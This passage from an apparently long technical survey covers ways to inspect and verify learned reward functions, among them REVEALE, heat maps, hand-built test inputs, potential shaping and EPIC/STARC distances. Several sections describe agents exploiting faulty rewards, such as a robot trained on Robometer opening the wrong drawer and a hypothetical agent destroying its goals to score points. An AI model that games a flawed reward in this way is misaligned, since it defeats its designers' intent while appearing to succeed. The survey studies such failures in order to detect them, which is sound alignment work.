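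Brown and colleagues derived the halving for ranked trajectories using several simplifications. An important one is that every wrong reward is equally likely to be eliminated by a random comparison. But a reward that is nearly right agrees with the intended one on almost every comparison, so few comparisons can eliminate it. With only two weights, a wrong weight vector at an angle of δ degrees to the right one survives a random, correctly answered comparison with probability 1 − δ/180. Averaging the probability of surviving k such comparisons, (1 − δ/180)ᵏ, over all angles from 0 to 180 degrees gives 1/(k + 1). Seven answers therefore leave an eighth of the ambiguity on average, and reaching 1% takes 99. With many weights, most wrong vectors lie nearly at right angles to the right one, so halving describes the first few answers better than it does with two weights.

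Real comparisons aren't random either. Brown and colleagues say that randomly sampling such constraints is infeasible in practice, and Mahmud and colleagues give a similar caution about their explanations. The lack of randomness might help as well as hurt, because REVEALE draws its alternative rewards from the posterior. These rewards tend to agree on what the trajectories have already determined and differ on what is still uncertain. In the car example, they would differ mostly in how they divide the penalty between the human and the dog, which is what the tester needs to judge.

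Saliency maps have a weaker guarantee because they don't show the signs of the weights. Under Proposition 4, one perfectly correct map leaves up to 2ⁿ candidate rewards for n weights, or four for two weights and 32 for five. The trajectory rankings can eliminate some of them, but they cannot distinguish −30h + 10d from −30h − 10d. Measuring the remaining ambiguity by volume would count the map as a complete success, because a finite set of points has no volume, even though the remaining set may not be safe.

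### The loss for neural rewards

When the reward is a neural network, a good estimate of the posterior is expensive to compute. Mahmud and colleagues instead train a single network R_θ, with parameters θ, to minimise

L_D + λL_E.

The first term, L_D, is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the ranked trajectories. The second term penalises wrong explanations, and λ sets how much they count. If the tester supplies exact attributions, L_E is the sum of the distances between these and the network's own attributions. If the tester ranks pairs of explanations, it is

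L_E = − Σ log [ exp(−αD₁) / (exp(−αD₁) + exp(−αD₂)) ],

where D₁ is the distance from the network's attribution to the preferred explanation, D₂ is the distance to the other one, and α controls how sharply the loss reacts to the difference. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, with closeness to an explanation in place of reward. With α = 1, distances of 0.5 and 1.5 give a penalty of 0.31, and swapping them raises it to 1.31.

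The constraints are now soft, so a mistaken answer pulls the network in the wrong direction without ruling out the intended reward. Setting λ to zero recovers ordinary learning from ranked trajectories. Gradient-based explanations require second derivatives during training, because the attribution is itself a derivative, but standard software computes these automatically.

### Results in five simulated worlds

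Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in the same five worlds they had used when varying the number of trajectories. DogWalk is the car example. In LavaLand, an agent crosses varied terrain to a goal, and lava never appears in training. In WaterWorld, the agent should avoid water, but the training water always occupies the same grid positions, so a reward can penalise those positions instead. In AVNav, a route-planning task, the best roads have few potholes, few accidents and good mobile coverage, but roads with good coverage tend to have bad accident records. In CoinRush, the agent collects coins and avoids enemies, and both have fixed colours in training. The researchers used linear rewards for DogWalk, LavaLand and WaterWorld, and four-layer networks for AVNav and CoinRush.

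The baseline learned only from ranked trajectories, using 128 for the linear rewards and 1,024 for the networks. Adding more trajectories no longer helped beyond those sizes. REVEALE added 64 ranked pairs of explanations for the linear rewards and 256 for the networks, enough to reach its highest accuracy. Every state the program had to explain came from the training data. The table shows the average reward that the resulting policies collected in the test environments over 60 random seeds, each with a new dataset.

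| | WaterWorld | DogWalk | LavaLand | AVNav | CoinRush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, trajectories only | −6.33 | −4.19 | −7.72 | −6.20 | 0.00 |
| Signed gradients, ranked | 2.00 | −2.01 | −2.50 | −4.41 | 29.11 |
| Signed gradients, exact | 2.00 | −2.01 | −2.50 | −4.08 | 29.34 |
| LIME, ranked | 2.00 | −2.01 | −2.50 | −5.07 | 29.34 |
| Saliency maps, ranked | 2.00 | −15.6 | −5.50 | −4.51 | 28.57 |
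| Policy using the true reward | 2.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.58 | 29.34 |

In LavaLand, the baseline policies averaged −7.72, while those based on signed gradients reached the optimum of −2.50. No training state contained lava, so the trajectories could not determine its weight, and the improvement must have come from the feedback on explanations. Ranked pairs did as well as exact gradients in all three linear worlds.

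The results for the neural rewards are less complete. In AVNav, even exact gradients fell short of the optimum, although the worst result improved from −24.0 with the baseline to −4.7 with ranked gradients. LIME did worse there than signed gradients when the tester only ranked explanations. Mahmud and colleagues attribute this to LIME's use of many neighbouring states, which can spread feedback errors more widely.

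Saliency maps worked in WaterWorld, where the question was whether the penalty came from the water or from its position. They failed in DogWalk, where the policies averaged −15.6, against −4.19 for the baseline with no explanations. Exact saliency maps gave the same −15.6, so imprecise feedback was not the cause. The maps showed that dogs were important but not whether hitting one was good or bad. This probably explains why the policies did worse than the baseline. A reward that gives dogs little weight makes the agent careless around them, but a large weight with the wrong sign makes it seek them out.

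Mahmud and colleagues nevertheless conclude that REVEALE with any kind of explanation improves on the older methods. Their claim is about how accurately the rewards rank test trajectories, and it is false for the policies' behaviour in DogWalk. In their workshop paper, saliency maps also did worse than the baseline in DogWalk (−13.5 against −6.10), and ranked LIME explanations did worse than the baseline in CoinRush (an average of 32.00 against 33.30).

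The size of the benefit also depends on how the researchers set up the test environment. In the workshop version of CoinRush, Mahmud and colleagues report a baseline close to the optimum of 35.00, so explanations could improve it only slightly. In the later version, the baseline collected nothing and the optimum was 29.34. They describe both versions as a game with misleading colours, and a reader who saw only the later result would think the older methods were much weaker.

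In DogWalk, Mahmud and colleagues report that policies based on ranked gradients or LIME still encountered risks 11% of the time, and that running into a human or a dog carries a large penalty. That risk figure is hard to reconcile with the table, where the same policies averaged −2.01, with a worst result of −2.1, against an optimum of −2.00. Saliency maps fail on both measures, so that finding does not depend on the 11% figure.

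### Who the tester was

The tester in the REVEALE experiments seems to have been simulated. None of the three papers on REVEALE describes a human participant, and the workshop paper calls the exact attributions "human-generated" but does not say who the humans were. The number of judgements also suggests simulation, since the ranked feedback would need about 42,000 for each kind of explanation if each of the 60 seeds used fresh answers. A simulated tester can compute the right attribution from the true reward, which the researchers know because they built the worlds.

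The experiments therefore show that correct judgements about familiar states contain enough information to repair these rewards, but not that people would make those judgements. A person looking at a road segment in AVNav would have to say whether the weight on mobile coverage was too high relative to the weight on accidents, and be right often enough for 256 answers to help. In the 2024 follow-up, Mahmud and colleagues describe assessment by explanations as simple and effective for non-experts, but they report no new experiment to support this. They plan to develop guarantees that allow for an inaccurate tester, which would address the assumption the existing propositions depend on most.

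### Rejecting a reward without repairing it

An older approach to the same problem is value alignment verification, which Daniel Brown and two co-authors proposed in 2021. The aim is to find a small set of questions that an aligned robot will answer correctly and a misaligned one will not. The questions can be about the robot's reward weights, the values it assigns or how it ranks trajectories.

In the car example, if the reward has the form w_h·h + w_d·d, two questions are enough to check that the car prefers stopping in every scene with a human or a dog. The tester asks whether the reward favours stopping for a human alone and whether it favours stopping for a dog alone. If both answers are yes, both weights are negative, so their sum is negative and the car also prefers stopping when both are present. Reward A fails the question about the dog.

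In *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, Panigrahi and Patnaik rebuilt the method from scratch and tested it in grid worlds, including some where the reward was a non-linear function of the features. They report high accuracy and few false positives or false negatives with a minimal number of questions. The papers on REVEALE do not report an independent check of this kind.

Mahmud and colleagues point out that value alignment verification can detect a misaligned reward but cannot correct it, whereas REVEALE turns each failed test into a constraint on the next reward. This difference is real but not fundamental, because "stop for a dog alone" is itself a ranking of two trajectories, which a developer could add to the training data after a failed exam.

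They also claim that the older method can check only situations that occur during training. This seems too strong, because the 2021 work includes a proof that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across an infinite set of test environments. Both methods cover unseen situations in much the same way, by assuming a structure for the reward that ties those situations to a few weights. The exam needs someone who knows the intended reward well enough to set the questions, or an algorithm that can derive the questions from that person's preferences, while REVEALE needs only someone who can recognise a better explanation.

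### Asking for reasons while the reward is still learning

Direct successors to REVEALE are hard to find. The 2024 follow-up restates the method, allows an automated critic to replace the human tester, and proposes explanations in ordinary language. Work on language models uses a related idea, explaining a reward model by how its scores change when responses are altered, as in *RewardExplainer* (2026).

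In ReCouPLe, the most similar method in robotics, the person gives the explanation instead of the learner. Hwang and colleagues developed it as a remedy for the problem in their coloured-cube experiments, which showed how a reward can depend on colour instead of size. Each time people compare two trajectories, they can add a short reason, such as "because it avoids collisions", to indicate which of the differences between the trajectories mattered.

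ReCouPLe uses a language model to turn the reason into a vector ψ and the description of the task into another vector, θ. A trainable network turns each trajectory τ into a vector φ(τ), and the reward is the product φ(τ) · θ. The method then splits the trajectory's vector into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Multiplying each part by θ splits the reward in the same way. Training pushes the part of the reward along the reason to account for the person's choice. A strict version also penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the remaining part. A looser version only requires that the part along the reason differ more between the trajectories than the remaining part does, which suits tasks where many reasons could apply. Hwang and colleagues report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of their baselines when the misleading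 correlations changed, and up to twice the policy performance in tasks not used to train the reward.

These penalties alone do not ensure that the network learns what the reason means. If the larger box is red in every comparison, the network can encode redness along the direction for "picks up the large box" and still satisfy every penalty. This shortcut stops working only when the same reason also appears in tasks where the larger box has other colours. ReCouPLe shares its language encoder across tasks so that reasons can be reused in this way, so its protection against a spurious feature probably depends on how much such coincidences vary between tasks.

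## Heat maps and hand-built inputs

The explanations in REVEALE rely on named features, such as humans and dogs. A reward that takes images as input has only pixels, and a tester learns very little from the influence of a single pixel. For rewards like this, Michaud and colleagues drew heat maps over the images to see which areas the reward depended on, and guessed from the maps how it worked. Then they built inputs by hand, including some that would never occur naturally, and checked whether the reward responded as they had guessed.

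They trained the reward networks by regression, fitting each network to the true reward on transitions from an expert policy. This should give a more accurate reward than learning from people, whose judgements are noisy and often biased. The faults they found therefore arose under favourable conditions.

### Gradient maps and occlusion maps

Michaud and colleagues' gradient maps are saliency maps like those in REVEALE, but they cover pixels instead of named features. Neither kind of map has signs, so neither shows whether increasing an input's value would raise or lower the reward.

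An occlusion map shows how much the reward changes when one area of the image loses its detail. Michaud and colleagues took their version from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, who had developed it for game-playing policies. The program computes an altered image

I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M,

where I is the original, A is a blurred copy and M is a mask that is close to 1 at a chosen spot and fades to 0 around it. The difference between the rewards for I and I′ gives the map's value at that spot, and the program repeats this across the image. Blurring a ball makes its position less certain without removing it altogether. The older method of covering an area with a grey square adds a new edge and colour, and the network may react to those. Researchers still use the blur: *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*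 (2025) adapts it to a layer inside an agent's network.

Whether a gradient map or an occlusion map works better depends on the size of the objects. Suppose a reward is 1 if the average brightness of a patch of nine pixels is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If a white ball on a black background fills the patch, the average is 1. Dimming one pixel slightly does not change the reward, so the gradient is zero at all nine pixels. Blurring the ball into its surroundings brings the average well below 0.5, so the reward falls to 0 and the occlusion map highlights the ball. Michaud and colleagues used occlusion maps for Atari games, where objects cover blocks of pixels, and gradient maps for a grid world in which a single pixel can be a whole object. Blurring has no effect in an area of uniform colour, so an occlusion map can miss a reward that depends on something being absent.

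Michaud and colleagues tried several more elaborate attribution methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, and found that they performed poorly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods like these two can do no better than random guessing at tasks such as identifying spurious features. They point out that once the question is defined precisely, running the model on many chosen inputs can work better. Hand-built inputs apply the same idea on a small scale.

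### A reward for a missing goal

The CoinFlipGoal grid world is an image of 11 by 11 grey pixels. A goal block appears at random in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the agent has to reach it. The true reward and the learned reward both take two images as input, the current state s and the next state s′. The true reward is 1 if the agent in s′ covers a goal block that was visible in s, and 0 otherwise.

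The gradient maps showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on s′. This surprised Michaud and colleagues because an agent standing on the goal hides it, so s′ alone does not show that a goal was there. They guessed that the learned reward was 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere in s′ and 1 otherwise. This rule is always correct in CoinFlipGoal because the only goal disappears from the image exactly when the agent reaches it.

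They then changed the number of goals by hand:

| Input | Correct reward | Guess | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent has just reached one | 1 | 0 | close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent has just reached one | 1 | 0 | negative |

The first two results confirmed the guess, but the third corrected it. The network seems to subtract reward for visible goals rather than add reward when none is visible, and many visible goals together push the total below zero. The maps could not have shown this because they gave only the location and size of each influence. On ordinary transitions from CoinFlipGoal, the learned reward closely matched the true one, so testing its accuracy on those transitions would have found nothing wrong.

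### The score display in two Atari games

Michaud and colleagues also trained reward functions for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and Seaquest, in which a submarine shoots at enemies. The true reward was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. The network received the four latest frames so it could detect movement.

In Breakout, the occlusion maps most consistently highlighted the ball, which makes sense because a point is due only when the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them. In Seaquest, they highlighted the score display, which changes in the same frame that brings the reward. The network could therefore predict the reward by detecting a change in those pixels, without recognising any digits. In Breakout, the score display changes one step after the reward, too late to help predict it.

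The researchers tested this explanation by removing the score from the images without retraining the rewards. The Breakout reward still gave 0 and 1 at the right moments, while the Seaquest reward became much noisier. The maps had correctly indicated which reward's outputs would change.

They also trained policies for ten million steps, with and without the score on the screen. The table shows the points those policies collected under the true reward.

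| | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

With the score display removed, the Seaquest policy trained on the learned reward scored 24% fewer points, and the corresponding Breakout policy scored 37% fewer. The Seaquest policy should have lost the most if dependence on the display had been the main problem. Removing the score also hurt the policies trained on the true reward, by 47% in Seaquest and 28% in Breakout, although that reward had not changed. The policies may themselves have used the display, or returns may vary a lot between training runs. Michaud and colleagues do not report a spread for these figures, so small differences between them mean little. But the figures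 provide no evidence that the fault in the Seaquest reward did much damage to the policy.

Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score display when testing reward-learning methods on Atari games. Others had already done this without first seeing the problem in a heat map. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in all seven of their games because a learner could trivially infer the reward from it. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) covered the score and the number of lives, and in Seaquest also the oxygen gauge and the count of rescued divers. Their heat maps of the Seaquest reward highlighted nearby enemies and the submarine.

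### Harmless errors and a serious one

The CoinFlipGoal reward is the one that still produced a good policy after Michaud and colleagues added a second goal, creating the TwoGoals environment. There, the reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal, instead of the correct 1, and slightly negative everywhere else, so reaching a goal still scored higher than anything else the agent could do.

Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because they detect major differences in a reward's outputs, along with many that do not matter. A map treats all changes in output as equally important, whether the reward is harmlessly rescaled or the best and second-best states swap rewards, which can change the behaviour completely.

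Michaud and colleagues could still describe a world in which the same reward would fail, one with an object that removes all the goals when the agent reaches it. The learned reward is close to 1 when no goal is visible, so a policy trained on it would head for that object and earn nothing under the true reward. If the episode continued for 50 more steps, the agent would collect about 50 points under the learned reward after making the task impossible.

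The learned reward is wrong by about 1 in both worlds. In TwoGoals it gives 0 instead of 1 for success, and in the world with the goal-removing object it gives 1 instead of 0 for a useless state. The size of an error therefore does not show whether it matters. An error matters when it makes an undesirable outcome score higher than the desired one, and that depends on what the agent can bring about in the new world.

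The researchers found this failure by reasoning from the rule they had worked out. No map displayed it, and they did not build the world or train a policy in it. Someone who knows that a missing goal scores 1 can ask what might make a goal disappear, such as an object that destroys it or an obstacle that hides it from the camera. The gradient map alone would hardly have led anyone to ask this, since it showed only that the reward depended on the next state. Running a policy in TwoGoals would not have either, because the policy did well.

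### How a plausible map can mislead

Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could give engineers a "false sense of security", because the methods can reveal problems but may also miss them. Brown and colleagues' occlusion maps of learned Atari rewards illustrate this danger well. The maps were published a year before Michaud and colleagues' work, though Michaud's team believed it was the first to apply neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions.

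In Pong, the maps highlighted mainly the ball and to some extent the paddles, as one would hope. Yet the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won or lost. In Hero, the maps highlighted the player's character, an explosion and a wall, all of which matter in the game. But the policy trained on that reward scored no points, while the best demonstration had scored 13,235. Brown and colleagues took the maps across their games as a sign that the networks were learning relevant features. That may well be true, but a reward can depend on relevant features in the wrong way, as the feeding robot's reward did with the position of its spoon.

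The evidence from policies is similar. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested some explanations by changing the game state. One map of a Breakout agent highlighted a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When they mirrored the bricks, the highlight did not follow the gap. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as prominent in the maps as the player's character. Replacing the score with random numbers made the agent play worse but left the maps almost unchanged, so similar maps could accompany quite different behaviour.

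Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. One problem is that blurring or masking pixels produces images that could never occur in the game, and a network's response to such images may be meaningless. Changing the game itself avoids this but requires a simulator that allows such changes. Some of Michaud and colleagues' hand-built inputs have a related weakness, since a grid full of goals never occurs in CoinFlipGoal. These inputs are still more useful than an image with a blurred patch, because a person can say what the correct reward would be.

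Heat maps have had some successes. Greydanus and colleagues trained one group of agents on frames in which a few pixels at the top encoded an expert's most probable next move, and another group on frames where those pixels were random. They could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed which agents relied on the extra pixels. As with the Seaquest score, the misleading feature had a fixed place on the screen, so any influence from there was suspicious. A map is less informative when the reward function responds to the relevant object but values it wrongly.

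More recently, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested trained agents on 32 variations of 17 Atari games. The agents did worse on most of the variations, even though the changes were meant to make the tasks simpler. These tests evaluate policies, so they do not show whether a reward function learned for the same games would have similar faults.

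### Built inputs for robot rewards

Camera images from robots are harder to interpret than Atari frames. *SIR* (2026) reports heat maps for a robot policy that closes a drawer. The highlighted area moved between the arm, the gripper and the drawer, and over the whole attempt it included nearly the entire image. *SIR* concludes that such maps are ineffective for interpreting the model. Hand-built inputs have worked better, at least in simulators where researchers can move one object without changing anything else.

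Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied Robometer, a current reward model that scores a robot's attempt from camera images and a written instruction. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained its policy on Robometer's score. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged.

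On the usual test of accuracy, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. The figure was 54%, barely better than chance, when the test included only wrong-drawer failures. To find out why, Luo and colleagues kept the recordings and changed the instruction to name the upper drawer. Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer. Its scores evidently depended much more on the type of task than on which drawer the instruction named.

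They also had Robometer score altered images. After each attempt, a program put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place and rendered the scene again. The average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-drawer failures, but only from 0.64 to 0.61 for successes. Most of the score for a wrong-drawer failure had therefore come from moving the wrong drawer. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. Rendering the scene again without moving anything back did not help.

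Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, use the same manipulation for teaching. A person moves an object while the robot's motion stays fixed, so only the object can explain the change in preference. In one simulated scene, the robot was supposed to avoid a laptop that stood next to a cup. Corrections to the robot's motion never showed that the laptop was the reason, but with one of the network designs they tried, moving the laptop did. The researchers generated the edits themselves and have not yet tested the method with users.

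Luo and colleagues also addressed the question that Michaud and colleagues had left open, namely which wrong scores will change a policy. If training keeps the new policy close to the old one, the best policy multiplies the old probability of each trajectory τ by exp(r(τ)/β) and rescales, where r is the reward and a large β means gentle training. At first, the frequency of an outcome therefore grows or shrinks at a relative rate equal to

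(average reward of that outcome) − (average reward of all attempts).

Before training, all attempts at the drawer averaged 0.32. The rate was +0.32 for successes and +0.29 for wrong-drawer failures, so both should have become more frequent at the expense of other failures, and both did. With the altered images, wrong-drawer failures scored 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, so training should not have favoured them, and it did not.

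The relevant average can cover only some of the attempts. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube but sometimes stacked a decoy, choosing between them by position. Stacking the decoy therefore replaced stacking the red cube, so Luo and colleagues compared the scores of these two outcomes. Before training, they predicted that decoy stacks would increase in one of three arrangements. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

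This check needs only 120 to 512 attempts by the untrained policy, compared with 5,040 for a training run. Someone also has to label the attempts in which the robot used the wrong object, so a person still has to think of that failure beforehand.

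## Simplifying a reward before reading it, or learning a readable one

Heat maps and altered inputs leave the learned reward unchanged, even if its outputs are hard to interpret. To give a tester something easier to read, researchers can search for a simpler reward function that leads to the same behaviour and plot that instead. They can also restrict the learner from the start to functions a person can follow, such as a few rules or a weighted sum of named criteria.

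### How shaping disguises a reward

Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, can make a reward very misleading to read. For example, suppose an agent in a corridor with three states starts in state 1 and gets a reward of 1 for entering state 3, where the episode ends. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potentials Φ of the three states are 0, 5 and 0.

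| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Moving from 2 to 3 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Return from state 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 |

An agent gains nothing by going to state 2 and staying there, although someone reading the shaped rewards would think that the function favours state 2 and punishes reaching the goal. Arriving at state 2 earns 4.5, but each step of waiting there earns 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and the discounted rewards for waiting forever add up to −4.5. The total is 0, which is also what the original reward gives an agent that never reaches state 3.

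Every potential except the starting state's cancels out along a trajectory, however likely the environment makes that trajectory, so the ranking of policies stays the same under any dynamics. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* cites a 1999 result that any other addition to the reward function will, for some reward and some dynamics, make every previously optimal policy suboptimal.

The states in which an episode can end must have a potential of zero. If the corridor episode stopped after one move, the shaped reward would give 4.5 and the original 0. This condition also explains why adding a constant to every reward changed the best behaviour in the earlier maze example. When γ is 0.9, adding 1 per step is the same as giving every state a potential of −10. That doesn't change the best behaviour in a task that never ends, but it breaks the condition in a task with an exit.

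### Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use this freedom to make a learned reward easier to interpret. They represent the potential as a table or a small neural network, adjust it by gradient descent to make the shaped reward as simple as possible, and then plot the result. The search only needs to evaluate the learned reward, so the reward can be a black box.

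Jenner and Gleave define simplicity in two ways. A sparse reward has a small average absolute value, so most transitions score close to zero and a reader can concentrate on the few that don't. A smooth reward has a small average difference between consecutive rewards, so a reader can follow the trend. Neither definition covers everything that makes a reward easy to understand, and they suggest showing the user the best result for each.

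In the corridor, the average absolute reward over the two moves is 4.25 for the shaped version and 0.5 for the original, so a search for sparsity would move away from the shaped version. If the search covered only these two moves, it wouldn't stop at the original, because potentials of 0.9, 1 and 0 make both rewards exactly zero. A plot of the rewards along a perfect route would then show only zeros, and the preference for the goal would show up only in moves that the agent should avoid. For example, going back from state 2 to state 1 scores 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19.

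The transitions used to measure simplicity therefore matter. In their grid worlds, Jenner and Gleave averaged over all possible transitions, and in a large grid, a reward that penalises every wrong move measures as less simple than one that rewards the goal. In a continuous task, they measured simplicity on transitions from expert trajectories, the same kind they plotted. A flexible enough potential could in principle hide the reward on those transitions.

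The search worked well when Jenner and Gleave disguised the rewards themselves. In a 10 by 10 grid, the original reward was 1 in one corner and 0 elsewhere. They shaped it with the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random potentials, and each time the search returned a reward close to the original. It also recovered a reward that favoured a diagonal path to the goal.

Learned rewards were harder to simplify. Jenner and Gleave trained rewards for the same grids on simulated preferences and on demonstrations from an expert policy. After the search, the goal tended to be a little easier to see in the rewards learned from preferences, but the plots still looked very noisy. The rewards learned from demonstrations were further from the true reward, and shaping could not remove the difference. In mountain car, where a car has to reach the top of a hill, the search left some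 noise but made the learned rewards much simpler, especially when the simulated preferences gave credit for progress towards the goal.

Jenner and Gleave think this remaining noise is probably error in the learned reward, because the search should have found something simple if the learned reward were only a shaped version of the true one. When they shaped the true mountain-car reward by hand in two simple ways, the search recovered the original up to a constant. With a more complicated kind of shaping, it simplified the reward without fully recovering the original, so some of the noise in the learned rewards may come from an imperfect search. Any error also need not be serious, because a small departure from the true reward may not change which policy is best. A tester can tell from the noise that the reward is wrong somewhere, but gets little idea of which situations to worry about.

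### When the set of equivalent rewards is too wide or too narrow

Potential shaping preserves the best policy, but a learning algorithm may find that policy more easily under one reward than the other. The original corridor reward gives no feedback until the agent reaches the goal, while shaping with a well-chosen potential adds a reward for each step towards it. Jenner and Gleave acknowledge that a policy trained on the learned reward may therefore differ from one trained on the simplified reward that the tester saw. The set of equivalent rewards is thus too wide for predicting how a trained policy will behave.

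It can also be too narrow, because it preserves the ranking of policies in every conceivable environment, and most rewards will only be used in a few. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that, in a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if one can be turned into the other by a combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. The last of these covers the earlier example in which rewards of 0 and 0 had the same average as +100 and −100.

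Allowing such moves might remove more noise from a plot, but it would also hide a difference that starts to matter once the odds of the two outcomes change. A tester worried about novel scenarios wants to see that difference. Which moves to allow depends on which features of the environment are certain to stay the same. If too few are allowed, harmless departures, like those of the reward that still produced a good policy in the two-goal grid world, remain in the plot and look like faults.

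### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

A developer who knows the true reward doesn't have to judge a plot by eye. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced the EPIC distance (short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two rewards without training a policy. It first removes any shaping by converting each reward R to

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

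where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers the reward of every move out of s by 1. It lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s equally, so subtracting one from the other cancels the change. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling are at distance 0, and opposite rewards are at distance 1.

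A small distance comes with a guarantee about regret, the return that an agent loses under the true reward R by following the best policy for the learned one. The regret is at most

16K‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K says how much more often the best policies make some transition than the sample does. The formula doesn't involve the dynamics except through K, so it can cover environments that nobody has tested. The price is that the bound may be very loose. With uniform sampling, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for a grid of 100 squares with four actions. The distance would have to be minute before the guarantee promised much.

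EPIC's main limitation is that it needs a true reward for comparison, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* suggests that developers could instead train several rewards with different methods or data and look for clusters, on the grounds that a large cluster is more likely to be correct. They could then interpret one member and use the bound to extend the conclusion to the others. This helps with errors that vary between training runs but not with the lone dog, because rewards learned from data in which dogs always accompany people could easily all be wrong in the same way. Jenner and Gleave also point out that comparing learned rewards cannot show whether any of them is correct.

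Later measures take the dynamics into account. Blake Wulfe and colleagues proposed one called DARD in 2022, which averages over transitions that can actually occur, but they did not prove a regret bound. The STARC measures of Skalse and colleagues remove both shaping and the harmless movement of reward between outcomes, scale each result to a standard size and then measure the distance d between them. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the learned reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, the loss from switching from π₁ to π₂ is at most

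U · (best possible return − worst possible return) · d,

with all returns measured under the true reward and U a constant. EPIC has no bound of this form. Its bound grows with the size of the reward, which shaping can inflate without changing the range of returns, just as a potential of 5,000 in the corridor would give enormous rewards and the same choice of route.

STARC also has a lower bound, so a large distance means that some change of policy would substantially reduce the true reward without lowering the learned reward. No measure can guarantee this for all environments at once, because if the next state were random regardless of the agent's actions, every policy would earn the same and no error would matter. STARC's lower bound holds for a fixed environment, so to assess a reward for a new environment, the developer has to supply that environment's dynamics or at least be able to sample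 from them.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC measure. The results were less convincing in Reacher, a continuous robot-arm task, where Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the real distance is 0. The estimated distance was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. These distances are in the right order, but sampling noise inflated them, so a developer could not have concluded from the 0.90 that the true and shaped rewards were equivalent.

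*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a STARC measure that runs from 0, when two rewards rank policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. It notes that almost all reward functions fall near the middle. Such a number can rank learning methods in a benchmark, but a tester would still have to read the reward to find out what is wrong with it.

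### Decision trees fitted to preferences

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) learns the reward function as a decision tree, which avoids the need for a separate explanation. Each branching point compares one feature with a threshold, for example by checking whether the distance to the goal is at least 1.16, and each endpoint, or leaf, holds a reward. A trajectory's score is the sum of the rewards of the leaves its steps fall into.

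To fit the tree, the program first estimates a score for each whole trajectory from the comparisons. It divides this score evenly among the trajectory's steps, and a leaf's reward is the average over the steps in that leaf. Suppose two ten-step trajectories score 20 and 5, which gives 2 and 0.5 per step. A leaf with four steps from the better trajectory and one from the other gets (4 × 2 + 1 × 0.5) / 5 = 1.7. The program keeps splitting leaves where this best separates high from low scores, then prunes the tree to balance its fit to the comparisons against its size.

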